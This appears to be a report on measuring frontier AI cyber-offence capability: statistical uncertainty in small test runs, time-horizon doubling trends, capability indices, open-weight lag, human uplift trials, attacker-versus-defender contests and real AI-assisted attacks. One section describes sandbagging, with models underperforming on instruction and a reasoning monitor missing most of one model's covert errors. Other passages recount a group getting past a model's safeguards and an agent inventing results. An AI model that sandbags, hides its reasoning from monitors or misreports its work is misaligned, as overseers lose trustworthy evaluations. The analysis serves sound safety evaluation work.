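Even a fair test with perfect grading gives an uncertain result if the testers run it only a few times. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For small samples, testers can calculate the interval without approximation. If a model succeeds in all 12 runs, the lower end of the interval is the success rate r at which 12 out of 12 would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving r^12 = 0.025 gives r = 0.735, so the interval runs from 74% to 100%.

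The same method gives an interval of 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. AISI reported these results at different times for the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. Two intervals can overlap even if there is a real difference, so a better check is how often two equally good models would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The table shows this for several published comparisons. In the CyScenarioBench row, success means solving a scenario at least once.

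| Comparison | Successes | 95% intervals | Chance of such a gap between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: later and first versions of Mythos Preview | 6/10 and 3/10 | 26–88% and 7–65% | 37% |
| Cooling Tower: later Mythos Preview and any other model tested | 3/10 and 0/10 | 7–65% and 0–31% | 21% |
| CyScenarioBench: Astra and Sol | 9/10 and 6/10 | 55–100% and 26–88% | 30% |
| Sandbox Bench: Astra and Sol | 10/22 and 1/22 | 24–68% and 0–23% | 0.4% |
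| FrontierCyber: Astra and Sol | 86/226 and 34/226 | 32–45% and 11–20% | Less than 0.1% |

Chance could easily explain the first three gaps, but that doesn't mean the models are equally good. The later version of Mythos Preview did better on both of AISI's ranges and completed more steps on The Last Ones. Together, these results make a real improvement likely. Chance also can't explain away a completed attack, because a model that has taken over Cooling Tower can do so at least sometimes.

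The differences on Sandbox Bench and on Irregular's FrontierCyber are much too large to be chance. Several FrontierCyber challenges may involve the same software, which would make the real uncertainty somewhat larger than the table shows, but Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. Astra's 12-point lead over Sol on ExploitGym is also well outside the margin of error of about 4.5 points. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 1.8-point lead over Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym is within the margin of about 2.6 points, so it could be chance.

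On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and Sol failed in all of its runs, which is also a clear difference. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes Sol as the control model. Even if Sol had only three runs, two equally good models would produce this split only once in 455 times. But GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 are no evidence that either is more reliable than the other.

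The obvious remedy is to run each model more times. Testers need about 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 40 runs on Zero Energy would cost about $6,700, which is little compared with five months of work on the range.

Repeating the same few tasks has limits, however. The newer version of ExploitBench has only 20 flaws. If each model always succeeds on some of them and always fails on the rest, more attempts would add no information, and the scores would amount to roughly 8 of 20 for Astra and 2 of 20 for Sol. Equally good models would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that Astra would also do better on other V8 flaws, but it is weaker than the gap in percentages makes it look.

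### Models that hold back or recognise a test

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested whether Astra and Sol could do this when told to. On a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI then told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their reasoning still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, run on the same answers, caught almost none from either model.

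Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol, which probably explains the difference. When AISI asked the models to restrict what their reasoning contained, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. OpenAI concluded that, if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". These tests show that Astra can underperform when told to, but not that it does so unprompted.

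The finding matters much more for low scores than for high ones, because a model can hide a skill but can't produce a working exploit on an unfamiliar target without having the skill. The finding therefore doesn't undermine Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI's judgments in the same system card that Astra is below the Critical level in biology and below the High level in AI self-improvement are less certain, because they rest partly on low scores on tests where the model could in principle have deliberately underperformed.

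Astra is often aware that it is being tested, which makes its results in propensity tests hard to interpret. This is less of a problem in capability tests, because awareness can lower a capability score only if the model also has some reason to do badly. Awareness alone therefore doesn't show that the score is wrong.

Testers can look for results that don't fit the rest of a model's record, such as failures on easy tasks alongside successes on hard ones. They can also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks. If the copy's score jumps, the original model probably already had the ability.

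The results of OpenAI's protein test deserve this kind of investigation. Sol scored 7.6%, while Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%. Choosing one of the five candidates at random would have been right about 20% of the time, so lack of skill alone doesn't explain the zeros. The models may have misunderstood how many candidates to choose, which would be a fault in the test. The zeros don't prove that the models are safe, because a model with no knowledge of biology could score higher by guessing.

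## Measuring how fast capability is rising

Even carefully checked scores don't show how fast models are improving, because the gap between two models depends on the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by one percentage point on Irregular's evasion tasks, by 12 on ExploitGym and by 32 on CyScenarioBench. Someone who saw only the evasion results would think that progress had stopped, while someone who saw only CyScenarioBench would think that success rates had more than doubled.

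The cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI collected use different scoring methods, including pass@1, pass@8, pass@12 and pass@16, and some give partial credit. Even within one test, a percentage point doesn't represent a fixed amount of skill. Going from 50% to 59% eliminates less than a fifth of a model's failures, while going from 90% to 99% eliminates nine tenths of them.

To put models on one scale, evaluators either express their ability in human working time or merge many tests into an index.

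### From human task times to a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) set out the method with 170 tasks. Each task's length is based on how long it takes skilled people who know the field but not the particular task. The horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, not how long the model spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

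Testers then run the model on all the tasks and fit a curve that relates its success to task length. A common choice is the logistic curve

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·log₂ t)))

where P is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The fit determines a, which raises or lowers the whole curve, and b, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a = 6 and b = 1. The model succeeds half the time when a − b·log₂ t is zero, so log₂ t = 6 and its 50% horizon is 64 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, a − b·log₂ t must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. That gives log₂ t = 4.61, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

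Another model with a = 3 and b = 0.5 also has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, but its 80% horizon is about 9 minutes, much shorter than the first model's. A horizon therefore means little without its success rate.

In its July 2026 post on token budgets, AISI describes its method as a "penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates", so the curve is of the kind described above. The penalty discourages extreme values of a and b, which the fit might otherwise produce when a model almost never fails. "Token-censored" means that AISI counts a success only if the agent achieved it within the token limit.

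### AISI's doubling times

A second fit, to the horizons of the best models over time, gives the doubling time. A doubling time of d months means that the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI found that the 50% horizon for cyber tasks had grown from under ten minutes at the start of 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. It estimated that the horizon doubled roughly every 8 months (2.8-fold growth per year) and called this doubling time an upper bound. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (5.9-fold growth per year). Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends. AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

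The earlier estimate of 8 months uses data going back to 2023, while the later estimate of 4.7 months starts with the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Leaving out the slower early years shortens the doubling time even if the recent pace hasn't changed, so the drop doesn't mean that progress sped up that much between November and February.

The February estimate depends little on any one model. Leaving out a single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of between 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold per year. The shortage of long tasks is a more serious weakness. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even within the limit of 2.5 million tokens. If each task counts once, a perfect record on six is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54% on tasks of that length (0.54^6 is about 0.025). The results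 therefore can't show the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 80%.

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. If every time were double the true value, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affects only long tasks would change the doubling time. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 15 minutes to 4 hours in 20 months, which is four doublings, or one every 5 months. If the tasks listed at 4 hours really take 2, there were only three doublings, or one every 6.7 months.

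The token limit affects both the horizon and how fast it grows. According to AISI's July post, the 80% horizon at the frontier is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in the suite that AISI described in May takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. The trend is also 60% steeper at the higher limit, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months and raise yearly growth from 5.9-fold to about 17-fold.

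These averages don't show that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer post on doubling times, so its published trend stops before the Astra models.

### Lyptus Research and METR

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, applied METR's method to 291 cyber tasks from sources including Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym. Ten offensive-security professionals helped calibrate the human completion times. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes Lyptus's finding that the 50% horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months counting only models released since 2024. The two best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours and were above both trend lines.

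Those horizons depend on the token limit, which was 2 million. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that raising the limit to 10 million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. If horizons double every 5.7 months, new models would take about ten months to bring the same improvement.

Horizon estimates can differ widely between two series, as a smaller forerunner of the study shows. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, reports a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of June 2025, when AISI's figure was over an hour. Peters ran each task once, relied heavily on AI assistance to estimate the human times, and anchored many of them to the fastest teams in hacking competitions. Using the fastest teams' times makes tasks look shorter, which lowers the horizon. In *AI task length horizons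 in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Peters accepts that this could be a significant reason why the horizons were so much lower than METR's for software. The doubling time, about 5 months, was still close to later estimates, as one would expect if the human times were too short by a similar factor throughout.

METR's software series covers broader skills than hacking. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

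| Series | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | From 2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Peters, cyber | 50% | Up to June 2025 | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| Lyptus, cyber | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, cyber | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
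| METR, software, calculated by AISI | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The recent estimates are similar, but they are not fully independent because they share a method and many of the same models. A flaw in the method, such as a tendency to overestimate how long humans take on long tasks, could make all of the estimates too short.

### Merging many tests into one index

A capability index can be computed from models' test scores, without data on how long the tasks take humans. The usual method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. This puts two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

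CAISI's index uses an approach inspired by item response theory, a branch of statistics also used in many school exams. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty has odds of 1 to 1. With 400 more points, its odds would be 10 to 1, a success rate of 91%. Another 400 points would make them 100 to 1, or 99%. The same gain in ability therefore raises the success rate by 41 percentage points the first time and only 8 the second.

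On the logistic curve above with b = 1, multiplying the odds by ten lengthens the time horizon about 4.9-fold. So as long as b stays the same, if an index of this kind rises linearly over time, the horizon has a constant doubling time.

Kimi K3's position on the index is less certain than those of the other models because CAISI placed it using ExploitBench alone, while the others had results from more tasks in more areas.

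Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a cyber index called Cyber-ECI. It converted each result to a percentage and adjusted some for the highest score it thought possible. It entered AISI's four tiers of CTFs as separate tests and split OpenAI's CTF scores at the point where OpenAI had rebuilt the set-up. Only one of the tests is explicitly about defence, and most measure exploit-building, so the index is a poor guide to how well models find flaws. Epoch AI also had to leave out Mythos Preview's result on Cooling Tower, because AISI reported that the model had completed it but not how many steps it averaged.

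On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably ahead of trend, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead is very uncertain. Much of Mythos Preview's gain came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench, which is Anthropic's test on financial programs that run on a blockchain.

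Some comparisons made this jump look smaller because they used the weaker, early version of Mythos Preview. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones almost as often as Mythos Preview and did better on a range of CTFs. Epoch AI's index also places the early version very close to GPT-5.5. The 7-month lead applies to the version Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing participants.

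Being 7 months ahead of trend also doesn't mean that competitors need 7 months to catch up. Anthropic had estimated that another company would take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. In June, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. The lead on that test was short, though one benchmark can't show that the models were equal overall.

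### Tokens and money per success

Cost per success can keep falling after success rates reach 100%, as it did between the two Astra models on Zero Energy. But the average can also rise when a model improves, if the new model solves harder tasks that are more expensive. Suppose an old model solves ten easy tasks for $2 each, and a new one solves the same ten for $1 each and ten hard ones for $20 each. The new model's average cost per success is $10.50, more than five times the old one's.

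Comparing costs only on tasks that both models solve avoids this problem. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses only tasks that both models solved on every attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on the single tasks, but it may have used more tokens. For a 100-million-token run on a range, AISI gives costs of about $85 for Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, a 71-fold difference. If the price ratio was similar on the single tasks, V4-Pro used about 1.6 times as many tokens as Opus 4.5 and was cheaper only because each token cost much less.

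Tokens are a better measure of a model's progress than money, because a price cut can make attacks cheaper without any improvement in the model. Money is the better measure of what an attacker can afford. Neither measure helps with tasks a model can't do. For example, V4-Pro's runs on cyber ranges were cheap, but on average they got less far than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier.

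### How far open-weight models lag

The lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is how long they take to match the performance closed models have already reached. AISI treats this lag as the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months. On 70 of its single-skill tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the range weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks a hacking skill or can't sustain a long plan.

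Other testers broadly agree about GLM-5.2. CAISI found it similar in overall cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which was released in February. Irregular put it in a similar range to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but the model solved none of the long scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Lyptus estimated a lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5.

Kimi K3's results show how much the lag depends on the measure. It completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs, about three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. It averaged 17 steps, close to the average for Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. On ExploitBench, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which Mythos Preview had done on 18 of the 41 flaws in the original tests. That lag was still growing, and nobody could say when an open-weight model would succeed.

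A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. If the frontier horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it is about 1.8 times as long as the horizon of a model four months behind. If it doubles every three months, the same lag makes it 2.5 times as long. So the difference in ability can grow while the lag stays constant or shrinks slightly. AISI's estimate is already dated, since the makers of GLM-5.2 announced its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

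### Which claims of acceleration hold up

Although the horizon series use different tasks and human completion times, they all show that the length of task models can complete doubles within months. Results from AISI and Lyptus both support the claim that progress has been faster since 2024. The earlier rate is less certain because Lyptus tested only three models from before 2024: GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR's series suggests a steady rate since late 2024, so the evidence is stronger for a single speed-up around then than for continuous acceleration.

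The jump in spring 2026 appears in AISI's time horizons, its cyber range results and Epoch AI's index. The index includes AISI's results, so it is only partly independent, but ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-Bench also support the finding. METR's software series shows a much smaller jump. Adding Mythos Preview shortens the series' doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. One model rarely changes a fitted trend much, but the difference is some evidence that the jump was larger in hacking than in software work generally.

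It is less clear whether the jump began a faster trend. Irregular found Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, whereas Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol. Progress looks more like uneven steps than a smooth curve. The FrontierCyber and Zero Energy results are strong evidence of another large advance in autumn 2026, but neither test yields a doubling time.

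Two other claims rest mainly on AISI's data. The first is that the trend is about 60% steeper with larger token budgets. Lyptus's result for GPT-5.3 Codex confirms that a low token limit can greatly understate a model's horizon, but one model's result can't show that the trend is steeper. The second is that the open-weight lag has narrowed. Lyptus and CAISI support a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months in the first half of 2026, but the earlier figure of 6 to 10 months comes from AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

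## Judging what a score implies for real attacks

Models can improve quickly without a matching rise in break-ins. To exploit the dental clinics' patient records, someone has to get a capable model, be willing to commit the crime, reach the clinics' systems, avoid being stopped, and turn the access into money or damage. Most evaluations cover only some of these conditions.

| Step | What tests usually cover | What they usually leave out |
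|---|---|---|
| Access to a capable model | Nothing, because testers already have the model and often switch its safeguards off | Which models attackers can get, and when |
| A willing attacker | Nothing | Whether cheap agents tempt people who would not otherwise have tried |
| A reachable target | Some tests start outside the target, but many ranges give the agent a foothold | How many real organisations are exposed in the same way |
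| Escaping detection | A few evasion tasks, and a few ranges with defenders | A security team that investigates and responds |
| Using the access | Copying a record or taking administrative control | Demanding a ransom, selling data or causing lasting damage |

### RAND's trial of people with chatbots

AISI commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to measure how much AI models help people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three complete attack chains. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest worked without AI.

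The differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among more technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

The models may still have helped, because a trial of this size can easily miss a moderate effect. Suppose 80 of the participants were novices and half of them had AI. If 48% of those with AI and 30% of those without it completed the easiest chain, the margin of error on that 18-point difference would be about 21 points either way. The harder chains could hardly show any benefit, because the completion rate would stay at zero even if a model helped people get halfway through.

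The novices benefited most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave the novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, AI could increase the number of willing attackers without making any of them an expert.

Half of the participants with AI also had requests refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured models with the safeguards customers get, and may understate what the same people could have done without them.

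### The re-test with agents

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents solved each CTF challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and people stepped in only to deal with unresponsive processes. In the original trial, even technical participants had rarely solved the harder challenges with a chatbot and eight hours.

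Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks of this kind. That is plausible, but the researchers ran the agents themselves, so they didn't test whether novices could do the same. The re-test also used newer models and replaced the chatbot with an agent, so its results don't show which change mattered more. Running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges would help separate the two effects.

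In one case, a model used progress that another model had already made on the target. RAND treats this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack. This carryover is also a weakness in the test, because it left the second model with less work to do.

### Why a human trial can miss what agents do alone

Someone using a chatbot to carry out an attack has to ask useful questions, understand the answers, run the commands and report any errors. A novice may fail at any of these steps even if the model can explain how to do it.

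Once a model is better at hacking than its user, its success rate when working alone shows what a beginner could do with it better than a chatbot trial does. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time alone and 20% with a chatbot, while the same model running as an agent succeeds 90% of the time. A chatbot trial would measure an uplift of 15 percentage points, but a novice who handed the task to the agent would gain 85.

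An agent's score without human help can understate what an expert could do with it, since the expert may supply the one step the agent can't manage. RAND's trial focused on people below expert level. A developer with a threshold based on uplift, such as Google DeepMind, therefore needs evidence about both agents working alone and experts working with them.

Human trials are also slow. RAND published its results more than eight months after the trial began. AISI estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would have more than tripled in that time.

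Competitions provide faster but weaker evidence. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, about 73% of the 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. The AI teams' advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, which fits RAND's larger estimates for novices. But the teams weren't randomly assigned, so the AI teams may have been more skilled or more committed to begin with.

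### When someone is watching the network

An undetected attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, gets the attacker caught with probability d, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If attempts are independent and the attacker continues until one of the first two things happens, then

chance of eventual success = s / (s + d)

If the success rate per attempt (s) is 10% and the risk of detection (d) is 40%, the attacker succeeds 20% of the time. If d falls to 2%, the attacker succeeds 83% of the time with no improvement in hacking skill. Only the ratio of s to d matters, so halving d helps this attacker as much as doubling s.

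This is why it matters that evasion barely improved from GPT-5.6 Sol (51% on Irregular's tasks) to GPT-6 Astra (52%). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an article on national access to frontier AI, reports that in March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attacks by then-current models as noisy and fairly easy to detect.

A model that sets off alerts in a test may still be able to avoid them. AISI notes that its early ranges didn't penalize agents for setting off alerts, so the agents had no reason to avoid them. Irregular's tasks are better evidence of this ability because they require evasion, although an agent that succeeds half the time already has some of the skill.

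A few researchers have added active defenders to their tests. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended networks but at most 55% of the time when AI agents defended them. On a simulated company network, a defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of captured machines by 45%.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with some of the same researchers, ran 20 contests on two networks. The attacker was always Opus 4.6, told to imitate one of five state-linked hacking groups. The defender, either Opus 4.6 or a much smaller model, had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attack.

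| Network | Defender | Machines captured in each of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Company, about 20 machines | Opus 4.6 | 6, 3, 4, 2, 8 |
| Company, about 20 machines | Smaller model | 12, 6, 11, 10, 10 |
| Military, about 15 machines | Opus 4.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Military, about 15 machines | Smaller model | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten company runs as wins for the attacker and all ten military runs as successful defences or draws. They conclude that network layout alone decided the outcome, because only the military network had strong internal barriers. The attacker captured the two military machines only after the defender's session had ended.

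The attacker also did worse against a stronger defender. On the company network, it captured an average of 9.8 machines against the smaller model and 4.6 against Opus 4.6. The run with two captured machines is also a doubtful win, since both were firewalls and the attacker got no further.

The defenders may have had little to do with the attackers' failure on the military network. In earlier work, an AI attacker needed about 48 hours to take over that network with nobody defending it, whereas these attacks lasted about five and a half hours. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had run out of new approaches well before the end. That makes it less likely that more time would have changed the result, but it doesn't show that the defenders caused the failure.

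The defender took between 8 minutes and more than 2 hours to notice the attack, and in three runs it never did. The usual signs were network scans and repeated failed logins. The attackers used none of the traditional methods of hiding, but in eight of the ten company runs they took over the defender's own monitoring software and used it to control other machines. Some defenders also exposed a password or locked themselves out.

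GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so a security team that reacted within two hours would have had time to interrupt it. But Astra might be harder to notice than Opus 4.6, and detection alone didn't protect the company network in these contests. The researchers tested a framework made by their own company, Alias Robotics. Independent tests with stronger attackers and human defenders would be more convincing.

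### Models working for defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before an attacker does. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a UK government trial in which teams used frontier models to search the public code of nine government organisations. They reported 407 findings, some of them critical, for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per finding, excluding the cost of the staff who checked and fixed them. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

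An attacker could have searched the same public code at a similar price, so the trial doesn't show that AI favours defenders. Defenders lost time after the search, because agents produced possible findings much faster than people could check them and each confirmed flaw still had to go through the normal repair process. The organisers also found that a well-structured search mattered more than the choice of model. Similarly, when AISI used coding agents to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human effort gave more useful results.

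Neither exercise involved responding to an intruder. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The mistakes in Balassone and colleagues' contests suggest one reason. An attacker's agent can fail repeatedly with little consequence, but a defender's agent that locks out legitimate users can shut down the business it protects.

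### What attackers have done so far

In September 2025, Anthropic detected the first publicly documented large cyberattack campaign run mostly by a coding agent. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that got past the model's safeguards and attacked about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, from finding vulnerabilities to sorting stolen data, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded. It also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check its work. An invented password wastes the attacker's time in a real campaign, whereas on a cyber range it only fails to score.

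The campaign was consistent with test results at the time, when no model had completed The Last Ones. The International AI Safety Report 2026 still said that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited" because models couldn't reliably carry out long sequences of steps, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. Models have since completed such attacks on several ranges.

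Evidence of wider misuse came later. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

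These statements don't necessarily conflict. Attackers may have used AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, or reports of the autumn's incidents may have arrived late. Martin gives no figures for the rise.

The NCSC said the attackers were using agent software built for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, but they exploited only familiar kinds of weakness and were easy to detect. The NCSC warned that future tools might be harder to detect.

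This matches the results from weakly defended ranges and evasion tests, but not those from later tests, in which the best models mastered zero-days and hardened networks. Accidental attacks by models under evaluation show the same pattern. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In the Hugging Face incident, the company's staff discovered and stopped the intrusion.

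The lack of more advanced criminal attacks may simply reflect which models criminals can get. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts open-weight models about seven months behind the frontier on AISI's ranges. If that lag holds, an open model as good as GPT-6 Astra at attacking networks would appear around April 2027. But AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Attacks seen in late 2026 are therefore a better check on tests of older models than on tests of Astra.

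### Do the tests overstate or understate the danger?

The tests may overstate the danger because real networks are actively defended. Many ranges give the agent a foothold and attach no consequences to the alarms it sets off, and capability tests often run without safeguards. Attackers also can't retry freely once a target has noticed them. Most of the attempts in the 2025 espionage campaign failed, even though a state-sponsored group was directing the agent.

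One argument that the tests understate the risk is that their budgets are capped, which AISI accepts can hide what models are able to do. Attackers can also improve their scaffold, help the agent when it gets stuck, and move on to another target after a failure. Suppose defences cut GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on networks like Zero Energy from 100% to 2%. At the median cost of $168 per attempt, an attacker could still try 50 networks for $8,400 and expect one success.

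Which view is more convincing depends on the target. For an organisation with unpatched software and nobody watching its network, a success on a weakly defended range is a realistic warning, and attackers have already shown that such weaknesses are enough for an attack to succeed. The same score probably overstates the danger to a well-monitored organisation that an attacker specifically wants to enter, because early detection can end the attack. Nobody has published a test that measures how large this overstatement is.

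The NCSC has acted on the more cautious view. It called the Zero Energy results "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Following that advice makes targets harder to reach, so it is useful even if the tests overstate what happens once a target is reached.

A more decisive test would run the same agent on the same network with and without a human security team, at several token budgets. Testers would tell the agent that detection ends the attempt, and record when the defenders noticed the agent, when they responded and how far it had got. If success stayed low at larger budgets, tests without defenders would overstate the danger to monitored networks. If success recovered with more tokens or repeated attempts, detection would only delay attacks. AISI plans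 to add active defences to its ranges, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests of this kind.

Testers would also need better records of real attacks. A count of successful break-ins can rise because agents succeed more often or because attackers make more attempts. Investigators could distinguish the two by reporting failed attempts as well. They could also report which model was used, whether the weakness was already known and how long the intruder went unnoticed. These records would still miss undetected attacks, so a fall in recorded attacks could mean either that defences had improved or that agents had become harder to detect.

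## Testing the safeguards and deciding who gets access

The attackers that the NCSC described in November 2026 used cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, so what they could do depended partly on those products' safeguards. Developers run capability tests with the safeguards off. These tests show only how strong the safeguards must be, so developers also test the product in the form customers will use.

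A capability score alone does not show what a model's public version will do. OpenAI measured how often GPT-6 Astra completes defenders' requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw can be exploited. The ordinary version completed 2.4% of them, and the version for approved defenders completed 92%. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5%, so the public got no more of this help from Astra than from Sol, although Astra is much better at hacking.

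Anthropic reported a similar contrast in June 2026, when it released one model as two products. Claude Mythos 5 is available to selected defenders with its cyber safeguards lifted, while Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone with them on. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyber evaluations. But nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those runs, so the result applies to plain requests and may not hold against a determined attacker.

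### The layers around a coding agent

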